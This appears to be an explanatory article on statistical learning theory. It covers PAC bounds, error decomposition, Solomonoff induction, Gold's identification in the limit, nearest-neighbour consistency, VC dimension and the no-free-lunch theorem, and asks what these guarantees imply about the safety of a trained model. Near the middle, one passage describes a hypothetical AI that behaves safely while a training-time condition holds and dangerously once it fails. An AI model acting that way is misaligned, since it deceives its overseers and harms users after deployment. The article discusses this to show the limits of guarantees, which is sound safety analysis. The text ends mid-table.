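# Statistical learning theory, deep networks and guarantees about what a trained model will do

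## What a guarantee about a learned model says

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new ones. It grew out of research on pattern recognition in the 1960s, especially by the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A second line of work began in computer science in 1984, when Leslie Valiant defined learning as something a machine must achieve in a feasible number of steps. The theorems relate the number of examples to the range of rules the learner can choose from, the desired accuracy and the desired confidence in that accuracy. Deep neural networks, the models behind most present-day AI, predict well even though they fall outside the conditions under which the best-known of these theorems are useful. How much the theory can contribute to a claim that a trained model is safe depends first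 on what its guarantees cover.

### A filter with a perfect record

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 messages that its staff have labelled "spam" or "wanted". After training, the filter labels all 10,000 correctly. A manager asks what it will do with the next million.

A perfect record on the 10,000 messages does not show that a filter will do well on the next million. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, describes a naive filter that memorises every message a user has marked as spam. If it blocks only exact matches, it too will make no mistakes on the 10,000, but it will let through every piece of spam with new wording in the next million. If 40% of that mail is spam and spammers never repeat a message, it will make 400,000 mistakes.

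A few terms make the manager's question precise. A *hypothesis* is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as the trained filter. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all rules the learner may choose from, for example every rule that adds up a score for each word and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. *Training error* is the share of the 10,000 training messages that a hypothesis gets wrong. *True error* is the probability that it mislabels a fresh message from the same source, so a true error of 1% means about 10,000 mistakes in the next million messages. The *generalisation gap* is true error minus training error, so if a filter makes no mistakes on the training messages, its gap equals its true error. When the output is a number instead of a label, error is measured as an average loss, such as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.

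The words "from the same source" express a strong assumption called *independent sampling* (often "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). It means that one fixed probability distribution produces all the messages, old and new, and that each draw is independent of the others. The distribution can have any shape, and the learner need not know it, but it must not change. Spammers who study the filter and change their wording break the assumption. This is a case of distribution shift, which has its own section below.

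The obvious way to pick a filter is *empirical risk minimisation*, which takes the hypothesis in the class with the lowest training error. Whether this is wise depends on the class. Suppose someone writes down a rule with a true error of 0.1% before seeing any of the messages. The chance that it classifies 10,000 of them without a mistake is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so a perfect record would be strong evidence that a rule chosen in advance has a true error below 0.1%. Empirical risk minimisation, however, chooses after seeing the messages. If the class holds a million rules with a true error of 0.1%, we can expect about 45 of them to have perfect records by luck, and nothing in the training data distinguishes those 45 from a rule that really is more accurate. The memorising filter is an extreme case of this problem. A guarantee for the chosen filter therefore has to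 account for every rule the learner could have chosen.

### The PAC guarantee

The standard form of such a guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A learning method has a PAC guarantee for a hypothesis class H if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a finite number of examples m such that, whatever the distribution, training on m or more independent examples yields a hypothesis h with

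Pr [ true error of h ≤ lowest true error in H + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the training sample. The sample size m may depend on ε, δ and the class, but the same m must work for every distribution. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, stresses that the guarantee is relative to the class. If the best rule in the class H mislabels 30% of messages, a method that reliably returns a rule with 31% error satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0.01.

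The number ε is how far the filter's error rate may exceed that of the best available rule. If ε = 0.01 and the best rule errs on 0.5% of messages, the filter may err on up to 1.5%, or 15,000 messages in a million. The number δ is the largest allowed chance that an unlucky sample produces a filter that exceeds this limit. If a hundred companies with the same kind of mail each draw their own 10,000 messages and train in the same way, and 10,000 is enough for δ = 0.05, then on average at least 95 of them will get a filter within the limit. The guarantee puts no limit on the errors of the other filters, and no company can tell from it which group its own filter is in.

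Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set out the original version of the guarantee, for programs that recognise whether a concept applies. He used a single parameter h to limit both the chance of failure and the error. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learned program misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases. It also never wrongly answers yes, a condition he adopted because the classes he studied permitted it. He assumed that some program in the class was exactly right, so his target was zero error. The later version given above drops that assumption and compares the learned program's error with the lowest error in the class.

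Valiant gives the example of an urn holding a very large number of marbles of S different types. He bounds the number of draws needed to have a more than 99% chance of seeing the types that make up all but 1% of the marbles. For ten types, the bound is about 2,900 draws, however common or rare each type is. The types still missing from such a sample are the rare ones. A type that makes up one marble in ten thousand will probably not have been drawn, but the guarantee still holds because the missing types together fall within the 1%.

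True error is an average over one distribution, so it puts no limit on the error for any particular input. If 100 of the next million messages are fraud warnings from the company's bank, a filter with a true error of 0.5% could block all of them without exceeding that rate. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) makes this criticism of the field in general. It points out that generalisation error, being an expected value, measures error globally, and it uses approximations to |cos x|^(1/4), which has sharp cusps, to show how a global measure can mislead.

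Other forms of guarantee share this limitation. In online learning, the learner predicts one case at a time and sees the right answer after each prediction. For some hypothesis classes, its total number of mistakes is bounded even if an adversary picks the cases. The essay *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* objects that such a bound gives no information about when the mistakes happen, so one could happen on a pivotal decision. The timing hardly matters for a spam filter, but it matters a great deal for a system that occasionally takes irreversible steps. For such a system, a smaller ε helps only if it is small compared with how often those steps occur.

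A PAC guarantee has two further limits. First, it does not require the learner to find the right rule. *VC Theory Overview*, an introductory essay, notes that a learner may never propose the correct hypothesis, even with endless data, and still satisfy the guarantee if its error is low. Two filters can agree on nearly all the mail that actually arrives and follow quite different rules. Second, Sterkenburg points out that the guarantee concerns the method, before anyone draws the sample. After training, it strictly implies only that a reliable method selected the filter in hand.

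### Where the error comes from

When a filter does badly, the remedy depends on the cause. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of a learned model into parts that match the possible causes. They start from the lowest true error that any rule whatever could reach. This floor need not be zero, because two people may receive the same newsletter and only one of them regard it as spam. What the learned hypothesis adds to the floor is its excess error, and

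excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

*Approximation error* is the gap between the floor and the true error of the best hypothesis in the class. A filter that only counts words cannot use their order or the sender's address, and training cannot remove the error this causes. *Estimation error* is the error added because the learner ranks hypotheses by their error on 10,000 messages instead of their true error. *Optimisation error* is the further error added when the search stops at a hypothesis whose training error is not the lowest in the class.

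Suppose the floor is 0.2%, the best word-counting rule has a true error of 0.5%, the rule with the lowest training error has 0.9%, and the rule the search returned has 1.2%. Then the approximation error is 0.3 points, the estimation error 0.4 and the optimisation error 0.3. Unlimited data would remove the estimation error, provided the class is restricted enough for training error to get close to true error for all its rules at once. Unlimited search would remove the optimisation error. The company can reduce the approximation error only by allowing a richer class, such as one that also uses word order, but this raises the estimation error for a given amount of data and usually the computing time.

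Researchers still organise the theory of neural networks this way. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same division but calls estimation error "statistical error". It recounts that early approximation theorems established what networks could represent without giving rates, and that from the mid-2010s researchers derived explicit rates in terms of a network's width and depth. Such results mostly show that the class contains a good network, which does not help if training cannot find it. In *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning*, Suh and Cheng (2024) observe that a line of results on the excess error of networks applies only to the global minimiser, the network with the lowest training error. These results therefore assume that there is no optimisation error.

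The split also has a weakness that affects the company's filter. Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that exactly one hypothesis in the class has the lowest training error. The filter has a training error of zero, so its search succeeded completely. In a rich class, though, a great many hypotheses have zero training error, including the memorising one, and their true errors differ widely. The filter's quality then depends on which of them the search reaches, and the line between estimation and optimisation error blurs. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, keeps the split to sort what is known about deep networks but studies how the parts work together favourably instead of treating each alone.

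### How a network is trained

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. With its weights fixed, a network is one hypothesis. All the settings of the weights together make up the class. Training usually starts from random weights. Because a count of mistakes does not change smoothly as the weights move, the designer substitutes a loss that does, such as a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. The computer then works out the gradient, which is the slope of the average loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

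new weight = old weight − η × slope,

where η is the step size. This is *gradient descent*. In practice engineers estimate the slope from one example or a small batch at a time (*stochastic* gradient descent) and repeat the step until the loss is low enough or the computing budget runs out. The procedure follows a single path through the class. It never compares all the hypotheses, and in general it comes with no certificate that the place where it stops is the lowest.

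Training that stops short of the lowest training error can still reach a low true error. For models that are linear in their weights and have a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, Bottou and Bousquet showed that stochastic gradient descent is a poor way to minimise training error but among the best ways to reach a low true error in a fixed computing time, because each step takes little computation and leaves time to process more examples. Their analysis does not carry over directly to deep networks, whose loss is not convex. Some theorems cover all three parts of the error for deep networks trained by gradient descent, but only under certain conditions. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) proves one for networks with more weights than examples, and relaxes the assumption that examples are sampled independently. Its optimisation lemma assumes that every step lowers the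 training objective by at least a set multiple of the squared gradient, and that the network stays close to a linear approximation of itself.

### When "unlimited" is the right word

Guarantees that are exact or free of assumptions need unlimited data and unlimited search, though this is often said of all the theory's guarantees. No finite sample can bring both ε and δ to zero on every distribution, because an unrepresentative draw is always possible. To be certain of finding the lowest training error in an arbitrary class, a learner would in general have to search the whole class. A guarantee in the limit may also be of little use, as the memorising filter shows. A version that stores every message with its labels, and answers with the majority label for that exact text, approaches the lowest possible error as messages accumulate without end, whatever their distribution, because it will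 in time have seen nearly everything that anyone sends. But this gives no idea of how close the filter is after 10,000 messages, or ten billion.

The summary is wrong for approximate guarantees over a restricted class. The m in the PAC guarantee is finite (the formulas for it come in a later section). The search can also be inexact. Bottou and Bousquet show that stopping within ρ of the lowest training error adds only an amount proportional to ρ to the error bound. Valiant's definition limits both the data and the search by requiring the learner to finish in a number of steps polynomial in h and in the size of the problem. He proved that some useful classes of logical expressions can be learned under this definition, one of them from random positive examples alone.

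The finite-data theorems apply in principle to ordinary neural networks. *VC Theory Overview* points out that their hypothesis classes have a finite m, assuming training finds a hypothesis that fits the data. But that m is far larger than the number of examples that is enough in practice, because it has to cover the worst task the network could represent.

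## Guarantees in the limit of endless data and search, 1964 to 1977

A PAC guarantee needs a restricted hypothesis class because it has to hold after a fixed number of examples. If the number of examples is unlimited, a learner can use far wider classes. Between 1964 and 1978, Ray Solomonoff, E. Mark Gold and Charles Stone each studied learners that assume very little about the source of their data but are still guaranteed to succeed eventually. Solomonoff's learner predicts a sequence, Gold's settles on a rule, and Stone's sorts cases into categories by comparing them with earlier ones.

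### A mixture of all programs

Solomonoff's task was to predict the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) points out that classification and regression can be rephrased as sequence prediction. The spam filter's task, for example, takes this form if the sequence lists each message in binary code, followed by its label.

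Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based his predictions on computer programs. He took a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and gave each sequence a prior probability according to the lengths of the inputs that make the machine print it. To picture the weighting, imagine typing a program by tossing a coin for every bit. A given program of L bits then turns up with probability 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves its weight. The probability of a string x is

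P(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output starts with x.

The predicted probability that a 1 comes next is P(x followed by 1) divided by P(x). Some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit, so the predictions for 0 and 1 add up to less than one. Solomonoff later rescaled the predictions to add up to one.

Suppose the mixture sums over only two programs. One is 10 bits long and prints zeros forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints a thousand zeros, then ones forever. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. After a thousand zeros, both programs still fit the data, and the mixture gives a probability of 1/1,025 that the next digit is a 1. If it is a 1, the mixture has made one very bad prediction, but the shorter program then drops out of the sum and every later prediction is correct.

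With all programs in the mixture, the total error still has a limit. Solomonoff wrote in his 1964 abstract that he presented few rigorous results, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* dates his first error estimate to 14 years later. The theorem concerns a source μ that generates the bits, possibly at random, and whose probabilities some program can compute. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest such program, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. At each step, take the difference between the mixture's probability for one of the symbols and the true probability, and square it. Then

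expected total of the squared differences ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

however long the sequence is. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the bound in this form. Rathmanner and Hutter leave out the half because they add up the errors for both symbols.

If the shortest program for the source has 1,000 bits, the total is at most 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347. Each step at which the mixture's probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most 34,657. When the source is deterministic, the bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. A wrong guess means that the mixture gave the correct bit a probability of one half or less, which adds at least 0.25 to the total, so there can be at most 1,386 wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same figure, about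 1.4 mistakes per bit of program.

In the proof, the program for μ is in the mixture, so the mixture gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. A predictor's log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over the whole sequence, the mixture's log loss can therefore exceed that of μ by at most K(μ) ln 2. At each step, the expected excess is at least twice the squared difference between the two predictors' probabilities. Adding up the steps and dividing by two gives the theorem.

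### The choice of machine

The theorem assumes only that a program can compute the source's probabilities. It does depend on the machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Solomonoff addressed this with the invariance theorem, which states that switching to another universal machine changes every K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. The memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* describes the invariance theorem as a characteristic element of the field he founded.

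Such a constant does not matter in the limit, but it can completely determine the predictions on finite data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that a suitable choice of machine can produce any probability distribution over sequences of a given finite length. A preference for short programs therefore does not determine the predictions for, say, the first million bits until someone chooses the programming language.

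To remedy this, Ebtekar and colleagues give the machine access to all the information the learner already has, so a program counts as short if it is short given that information. They prove that a rival predictor can then have a substantially lower log loss only if its code contains additional information about the data. This result only compares predictors, and they accept that it does not ensure accurate predictions.

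### Why no computer can run it

Computing P(x) exactly would require identifying every program that eventually prints x. Some programs print it only after an enormous delay and others never do, and no general procedure can distinguish the two. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in the 1930s. A computer can run all programs side by side and add each one's weight when it prints x. The running total rises towards P(x), but there is no general way to calculate how much is still missing.

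The delays can be vast even for tiny programs. Ebtekar and colleagues cite results on the simplest Turing machines. Among five-state machines that eventually stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. One six-state machine takes so many steps before stopping that the number of atoms in the universe is negligible by comparison.

No computable predictor can satisfy Solomonoff's theorem, so a better method of calculation would not help. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can write a program that uses it to generate a sequence. At each step the program computes the predictor's probability for a 1, then prints 0 if that probability is at least one half and 1 otherwise. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence has a finite K. Yet the predictor's squared error is at least 0.25 at every step,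 so its total is at least 1,000 after 4,000 steps and grows without limit, whereas the total for Solomonoff's mixture on the same sequence is finite.

Solomonoff did not regard this as a practical obstacle. A 2009 abstract of his, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, maintains that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". His proposal was to find programs with as much total weight as possible in the time available, and Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, acknowledged that one can never know whether a given program has the greatest weight. Such approximations may predict well, but the theorem covers only the full mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that competes with every fast, short program, at a cost in running time that grows exponentially with the program's length. For a program of 1,000 bits the factor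 is around 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. (Practical limits on search have a section of their own below.)

### Settling on the right rule without knowing it

Solomonoff's mixture never reduces to a single program. Gold (1967) asked when a learner can find the right rule and keep to it. He defined a language as a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The learner knows that the unknown language belongs to a given class. At each of infinitely many steps, it receives one piece of information about the language and guesses which one it is. The class is *identifiable in the limit* if there is an algorithm whose guesses, for every language in the class, are all the same and correct from some finite time on.

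Suppose each possible language consists of the strings of the letter a up to some maximum length N, which the learner does not know. The strings can arrive in any order, with repeats, as long as each appears at least once. The learner can guess that N is the length of the longest string so far. If N is 7, the guess becomes 7 when "aaaaaaa" first arrives and never changes again.

Nobody can tell from the data that this has happened. If N were 8, the first million strings could be the same, and the eight-letter string could arrive afterwards. A learner that declared its guess final after a million strings would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. Waiting for more strings would not help, because the eight-letter string could arrive later still. The learner is certain to reach the right answer in finite time, but there is no upper limit on how long this takes.

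If the class also includes the language with no maximum length, no learner can identify every language in it. An adversary first repeats "a" until the learner guesses N = 1, as it must at some point if it can identify that language. The adversary then adds "aa" and repeats the two strings until the learner guesses N = 2, and so on. Every string of a's eventually appears, so the correct answer is "no maximum", but the learner changes its guess infinitely often. Gold used this argument to prove that no learner can identify, from examples alone, a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The result rules out even the regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) sets out the exact condition for success, which Dana Angluin found in 1980.

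Gold's positive result uses an *informant*, which gives the learner strings labelled as inside or outside the language. The learner goes through a list of all the grammars in the class and guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong grammar ahead of the right one differs from it on some string, and is ruled out permanently when that string appears. Gold showed that this method can identify the context-sensitive languages, a much wider class than the regular ones. His learner is computable, unlike Solomonoff's method, but it may have to test an enormous number of grammars. It also cannot detect when its guess is right, because a grammar further down the list may agree with all the labels so far and differ from the current guess on the next string.

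Recent work relaxes the task. *On the Limits of Language Generation* builds on a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who were inspired by large language models and asked only that the learner eventually produce new strings that belong to the language. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) calls the contrast with Gold striking, because this is possible for every countable family of infinite languages. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) allows the learner a short list of guesses, one of which must be right from some time on. In the example above, it is enough to guess both that the maximum is the longest length so far and that there is no maximum. One of the two guesses is always right in the end, but the learner may never find out which.

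### Voting among neighbours

Stone's result uses the same statistical setting as the spam filter, in which examples are drawn independently and the lowest possible error may be above zero. A learning method is *universally consistent* if, for any distribution, its true error approaches that lowest value as the number of examples grows. The memorising filter described earlier does so only because the same messages keep recurring. If the inputs were measurements that never repeat exactly, it would find no stored match for a new one.

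The nearest-neighbour rule looks up similar cases instead. Suppose each message is a point whose coordinates are numbers such as its length and its count of links. To label a new message, the rule finds the k closest of the n training messages and takes a majority vote among their labels. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, studied a general family of methods that take a weighted average of past examples' labels, and constructed consistent weights from nearest neighbours. Devroye and Gyorfi (1994), in *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates*, credit him with the first proof that a method can be consistent for all distributions, provided that any numerical outcomes have a finite average size. The nearest-neighbour rule is consistent if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero.

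Increasing k removes the effect of chance in the labels. Suppose that 70% of the messages in a small region are spam. The best possible rule labels them all spam and is wrong 30% of the time. A rule that copies the label of a single neighbour is wrong whenever the two labels differ, which is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, and more data will not reduce this error. With 101 neighbours, the majority label is almost always "spam", so the error is very close to 30%.

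The voters stay relevant because they are a shrinking share of the data. If k is the square root of n, 10,000 messages give 100 voters, the nearest 1% of the data, and a million messages give 1,000 voters, the nearest 0.1%. The vote gets both larger and more local. If k were instead a fixed tenth of n, the vote would always average over a tenth of all mail and miss any finer distinction.

Stone's theorem holds whatever the distribution, but it assumes that the points have a finite number of coordinates. Collins, Kumari and Pestov (2020), in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension*, recount a counterexample with infinitely many coordinates, which they adapt from a 1979 construction by the mathematician David Preiss. A fixed rule determines every label, so the lowest possible error is zero. But as a ball around any class 1 point shrinks, the share of its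 probability belonging to class 1 falls towards zero. The point's nearest neighbours therefore get ever closer as data accumulate, but nearly all of them have the wrong label. Collins and colleagues also show that Stone's method of proof works in a broad family of other spaces, and leave open whether the k-nearest-neighbour rule is universally consistent anywhere else.

### Data and search as separate demands

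The nearest-neighbour rule hardly searches at all. It stores the examples and measures n distances for each new case, and its guarantee depends entirely on the supply of data. Solomonoff's mixture, at the other extreme, needs unlimited computation. Its total squared error on a source of 1,000 bits then stays below 347, even if the sequence never ends. Without unlimited computation, endless data cannot make up for the missing search, because Putnam's construction defeats every predictor that a computer can run. Guarantees that assume unlimited data and unlimited search can therefore depend on the two in very different proportions.

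None of these guarantees gives a point after which one can trust the learner. For the nearest-neighbour rule, the number of examples needed depends on how finely the true pattern varies, which the user does not know. If spam and wanted mail alternate on a scale smaller than the region holding the nearest 1% of messages, 10,000 examples are too few. For some distributions learning is arbitrarily slow, as the next section explains.

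In Solomonoff's case the unknown quantity is K. He wrote that we normally will not know its value, and gave an example of how this can mislead us. Someone asks a system many questions about algebra until its errors are small, then switches to linguistics, and the errors return. This is consistent with the theorem because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer program, and so a larger K, than one that can answer only the algebra questions. Good performance so far therefore doesn't show how much of the total error is still to come.

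Even if K were known, the errors could come at any time, as with the mistake bounds in online learning. If the errors in individual bits shrink steadily, their finite total implies that they fall faster than 1/n. Solomonoff drew this conclusion without the condition, but the errors need not shrink steadily. In the two-program example, the switch from zeros to ones could come after a trillion steps instead of a thousand. Writing the larger number takes about 30 more bits, which raises the bound by only about 10, but the bad prediction then comes after a trillion correct ones.

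Ebtekar and colleagues describe the same problem for AI systems. Suppose some condition holds throughout training but fails once the system is in use. Safe responses in the training data then fit the rule "be safe" and the rule "be safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise" equally well. A learner that gives shorter programs more weight will usually prefer the first rule because it has no exception to spell out. But if the exception takes only a few bits to write, the preference is weak, and no amount of data from before the condition fails can rule out the second rule.

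## Guarantees from limited data and what they require, 1971 to 2021

In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way to calculate how many examples are enough for suitably restricted classes. Sterkenburg credits Anselm Blumer and colleagues with first spelling out, in papers from 1986 and 1989, how this work connects to Valiant's definition of learning. The resulting theory gives finite sample sizes for some hypothesis classes and proves that no finite sample is enough for others.

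### Counting the rules in a finite class

Suppose the hypothesis class H is finite and at least one rule in it never makes a mistake. The learner returns any rule that fits all m training examples. Call a rule bad if its true error is above ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that even one of them fits all the data is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

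m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule that fits the data has a true error of at most ε. The learner can then pick any of these rules and the error bound will hold.

For a spam filter chosen from a million rules, with 10,000 training messages and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ε = 0.17%, or about 1,700 mistakes in the next million messages. The formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules, so choosing from a trillion rules raises ε only to 0.31%.

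Assuming that some rule is perfect greatly reduces the number of examples needed. If one exists, a single mistake rules out a candidate. Otherwise the learner may have to tell a rule with 30% error from one with 31%, and chance fluctuations in the measured error shrink only as 1/√m. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such fluctuations, then gives a sample size of 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². For a million rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, dropping the assumption raises the requirement from about 1,700 examples to about 350,000.

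The formula also applies to neural networks, because a computer stores each weight with limited precision. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 16 million bits to set, so its class holds at most 2^16,000,000 rules, and ln|H| is about 11.09 million. With ε = δ = 0.01,

m = (11,090,355 + 4.6) / 0.01 ≈ 1.1 billion examples,

or about 1,100 for every weight. Nearly all of this comes from the size of the class. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% would take only about 920 more examples. Dropping the assumption of a perfect network would raise the requirement to about 220 billion.

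The guarantee for this network therefore needs a search that finds a setting with no training mistakes and a finite number of examples, though often far more than real networks are trained on.

### Counting the labellings in an infinite class

Many useful classes are infinite. Suppose a filter scores each message and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. The threshold can be any real number, so the class contains infinitely many rules. ln|H| is then infinite, and the formula above gives no finite sample size.

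Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings instead of rules. On 10,000 messages with different scores, the thresholds produce only 10,001 labellings, because two thresholds that fall between the same neighbouring scores agree on every message. The *growth function* G(r) is the largest number of labellings a class can produce on any r examples. It is r + 1 for thresholds and 2^r for a class that can label any set of examples in every possible way.

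They proved that G(r) either equals 2^r for every r or is at most r^n + 1, where n is the smallest sample size at which the class always misses at least one labelling. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, so in the second case it is n − 1. A threshold can block or pass any single message, but it cannot block the lower-scoring of two messages and pass the higher-scoring one, so the VC dimension of the class of thresholds is 1. If each message has two scores and the filter divides the plane with a straight line, the dimension is 3. A line can divide the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

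The proof that a limited growth function is enough uses an imaginary second sample of the same size. If some rule has a training error far from its true error, its errors on the two samples will probably differ as well, so it is enough to bound that difference. On the 2m examples together, the class produces at most G(2m) labellings, and from here on it can be treated like a finite class. For any one labelling, chance alone decides which examples fall in which half, so a large imbalance is very unlikely. Adding up over all the labellings gives, for m ≥ 2/ε²,

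Pr [ for some rule in the class, training error and true error differ by more than ε ] ≤ 4 · G(2m) · e^(−ε²m/8).

For the threshold filter with ε = δ = 0.01, this requires about 1.7 million examples. If G grows like a power of m, the exponential eventually shrinks faster than G grows, and the right-hand side approaches zero. But if G(2m) is 2^(2m), the right-hand side grows without limit, and the bound is useless at every sample size.

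When the bound is small, training error is close to true error for all the rules at once. This property, *uniform convergence*, justifies empirical risk minimisation. The chosen rule's training error is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, and each rule's training error is within ε of its true error. The chosen rule's true error is therefore at most 2ε higher than the best rule's.

For rules with two possible labels, the converse also holds. The result that Sterkenburg calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory states that a class has a PAC guarantee exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The number of examples needed is then between two fixed multiples of

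(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

Learning is faster if some rule in the class makes no errors. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives the best possible worst-case error in that setting as roughly d/n after n examples.

The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to d. Sterkenburg gives the standard example of sine curves, sin(αx), where α is the only parameter. Making the wave oscillate fast enough allows any labelling of any number of suitably placed points. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no sample size for this class works for every distribution.

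In neural networks the dimension depends on depth as well as on the number of weights. The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For networks of such units with W weights and L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) gives

c · W L log(W/L) < VC dimension < C · W L log W,

where c and C are constants. Unless a network has almost as many layers as weights, the two sides differ only by a constant factor. For a million weights in 20 layers, W L log W is about 400 million with logarithms to base 2. This formula is for weights that can be any real number. With 16-bit weights the dimension cannot exceed 16 million, because labelling d points in every possible way takes at least 2^d different rules. On either count, d is finite but much larger than the number of weights.

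### Why a class that can express anything has no sample size

The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that without a restricted class of hypotheses, no learning method can guarantee low error on every distribution from limited data. The version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook covers any method for learning two labels and any sample size smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For each such method and sample size, there is a distribution for which some rule is never wrong, but the method has a probability of at least 1/7 of returning a hypothesis with a true error of at least 1/8.

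The constants come from averaging over all the ways of labelling 2m equally likely inputs. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen. Whatever the method predicts for an unseen input is wrong in exactly half of the labellings that agree with the sample. The method's average error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so its expected error is at least 1/4 for at least one labelling. For that labelling, the error must reach 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise its expected value would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

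More data does not remove the problem if there are always more possible inputs. The argument uses twice as many possible messages as training messages: 20,000 for 10,000, and two million for a million. A class with infinite VC dimension contains all the labellings the proof requires, however large the training set is. For such a class, no finite amount of data gives a guarantee for every distribution.

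Sterkenburg points out that a method with a more suitable class succeeds where another method fails. The theorem therefore does not show that learning fails on real tasks, and choosing a class means assuming something about the task.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this by counting functions. An unknown function has 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs, both numbered 0 to 18. Someone observes that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and wants to predict its output for 0. The other 16 inputs can have any outputs, so 19^16 functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. For each of the 19 possible outputs for 0, there are about 15 quintillion such functions, the same number in every case.

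Two functions fit all three observations. One returns its input, so its answer is 0, and most people would guess this one. The other is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with the result reduced to its remainder after division by 19, and it returns 9. The size of their classes gives no reason to prefer the first. It belongs to the class of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, and the second belongs to the class of all functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members, so the finite-class formula gives the same sample size for both. If the true function is the second, most samples of three or more points will not fit any straight line.

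The VC dimension does not distinguish such classes either. For any fixed rule, flipping every hypothesis's label on the inputs to which the rule assigns a 1 leaves the VC dimension of the class unchanged. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the VC dimension measures how flexible a class is but gives no reason to prefer one kind of function to another.

Past experience can supply the preference only if one already assumes that new problems resemble old ones. The same count applies to a series of learning problems. Even after someone has learned the complete function in each earlier problem, every function remains possible in the next one, and the numbers of ways to continue the series are again equal. The argument, however, counts all functions equally. If the tasks people face come from a small part of the 19^19 possible functions, a learner whose preferences match that part can do very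 well, but the count cannot show that its preferences match.

### How slow learning can be

In the no-free-lunch theorem, the distribution on which a learner does badly may change with the sample size. But a user typically keeps collecting data from one source. The nearest-neighbour rule approaches the lowest possible error on any such source, so one might hope that its error eventually falls towards that limit at some minimum speed.

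Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that universal consistency guarantees that a method's error approaches the lowest possible error, but not how quickly. For any learning method and any sequence of margins that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a fixed distribution on which the method's error exceeds the lowest possible error by more than the margin at infinitely many sample sizes. The margin could be 1/ln(ln n), for example, where n is the sample size, which is still 0.30 when n is a trillion. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) stress that this differs from worst-case bounds, in which the bad distribution can change with n.

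Bousquet and colleagues asked which timetables are possible for a given class if the speed may depend on the distribution. They assume that the class contains rules with a true error as close to zero as one likes. Apart from trivial classes of one or two rules, they found that exactly three speeds occur:

| Best possible speed | Error after n examples | Example of a class |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | falls like e^(−n) | any finite class of three or more rules; thresholds at whole numbers |
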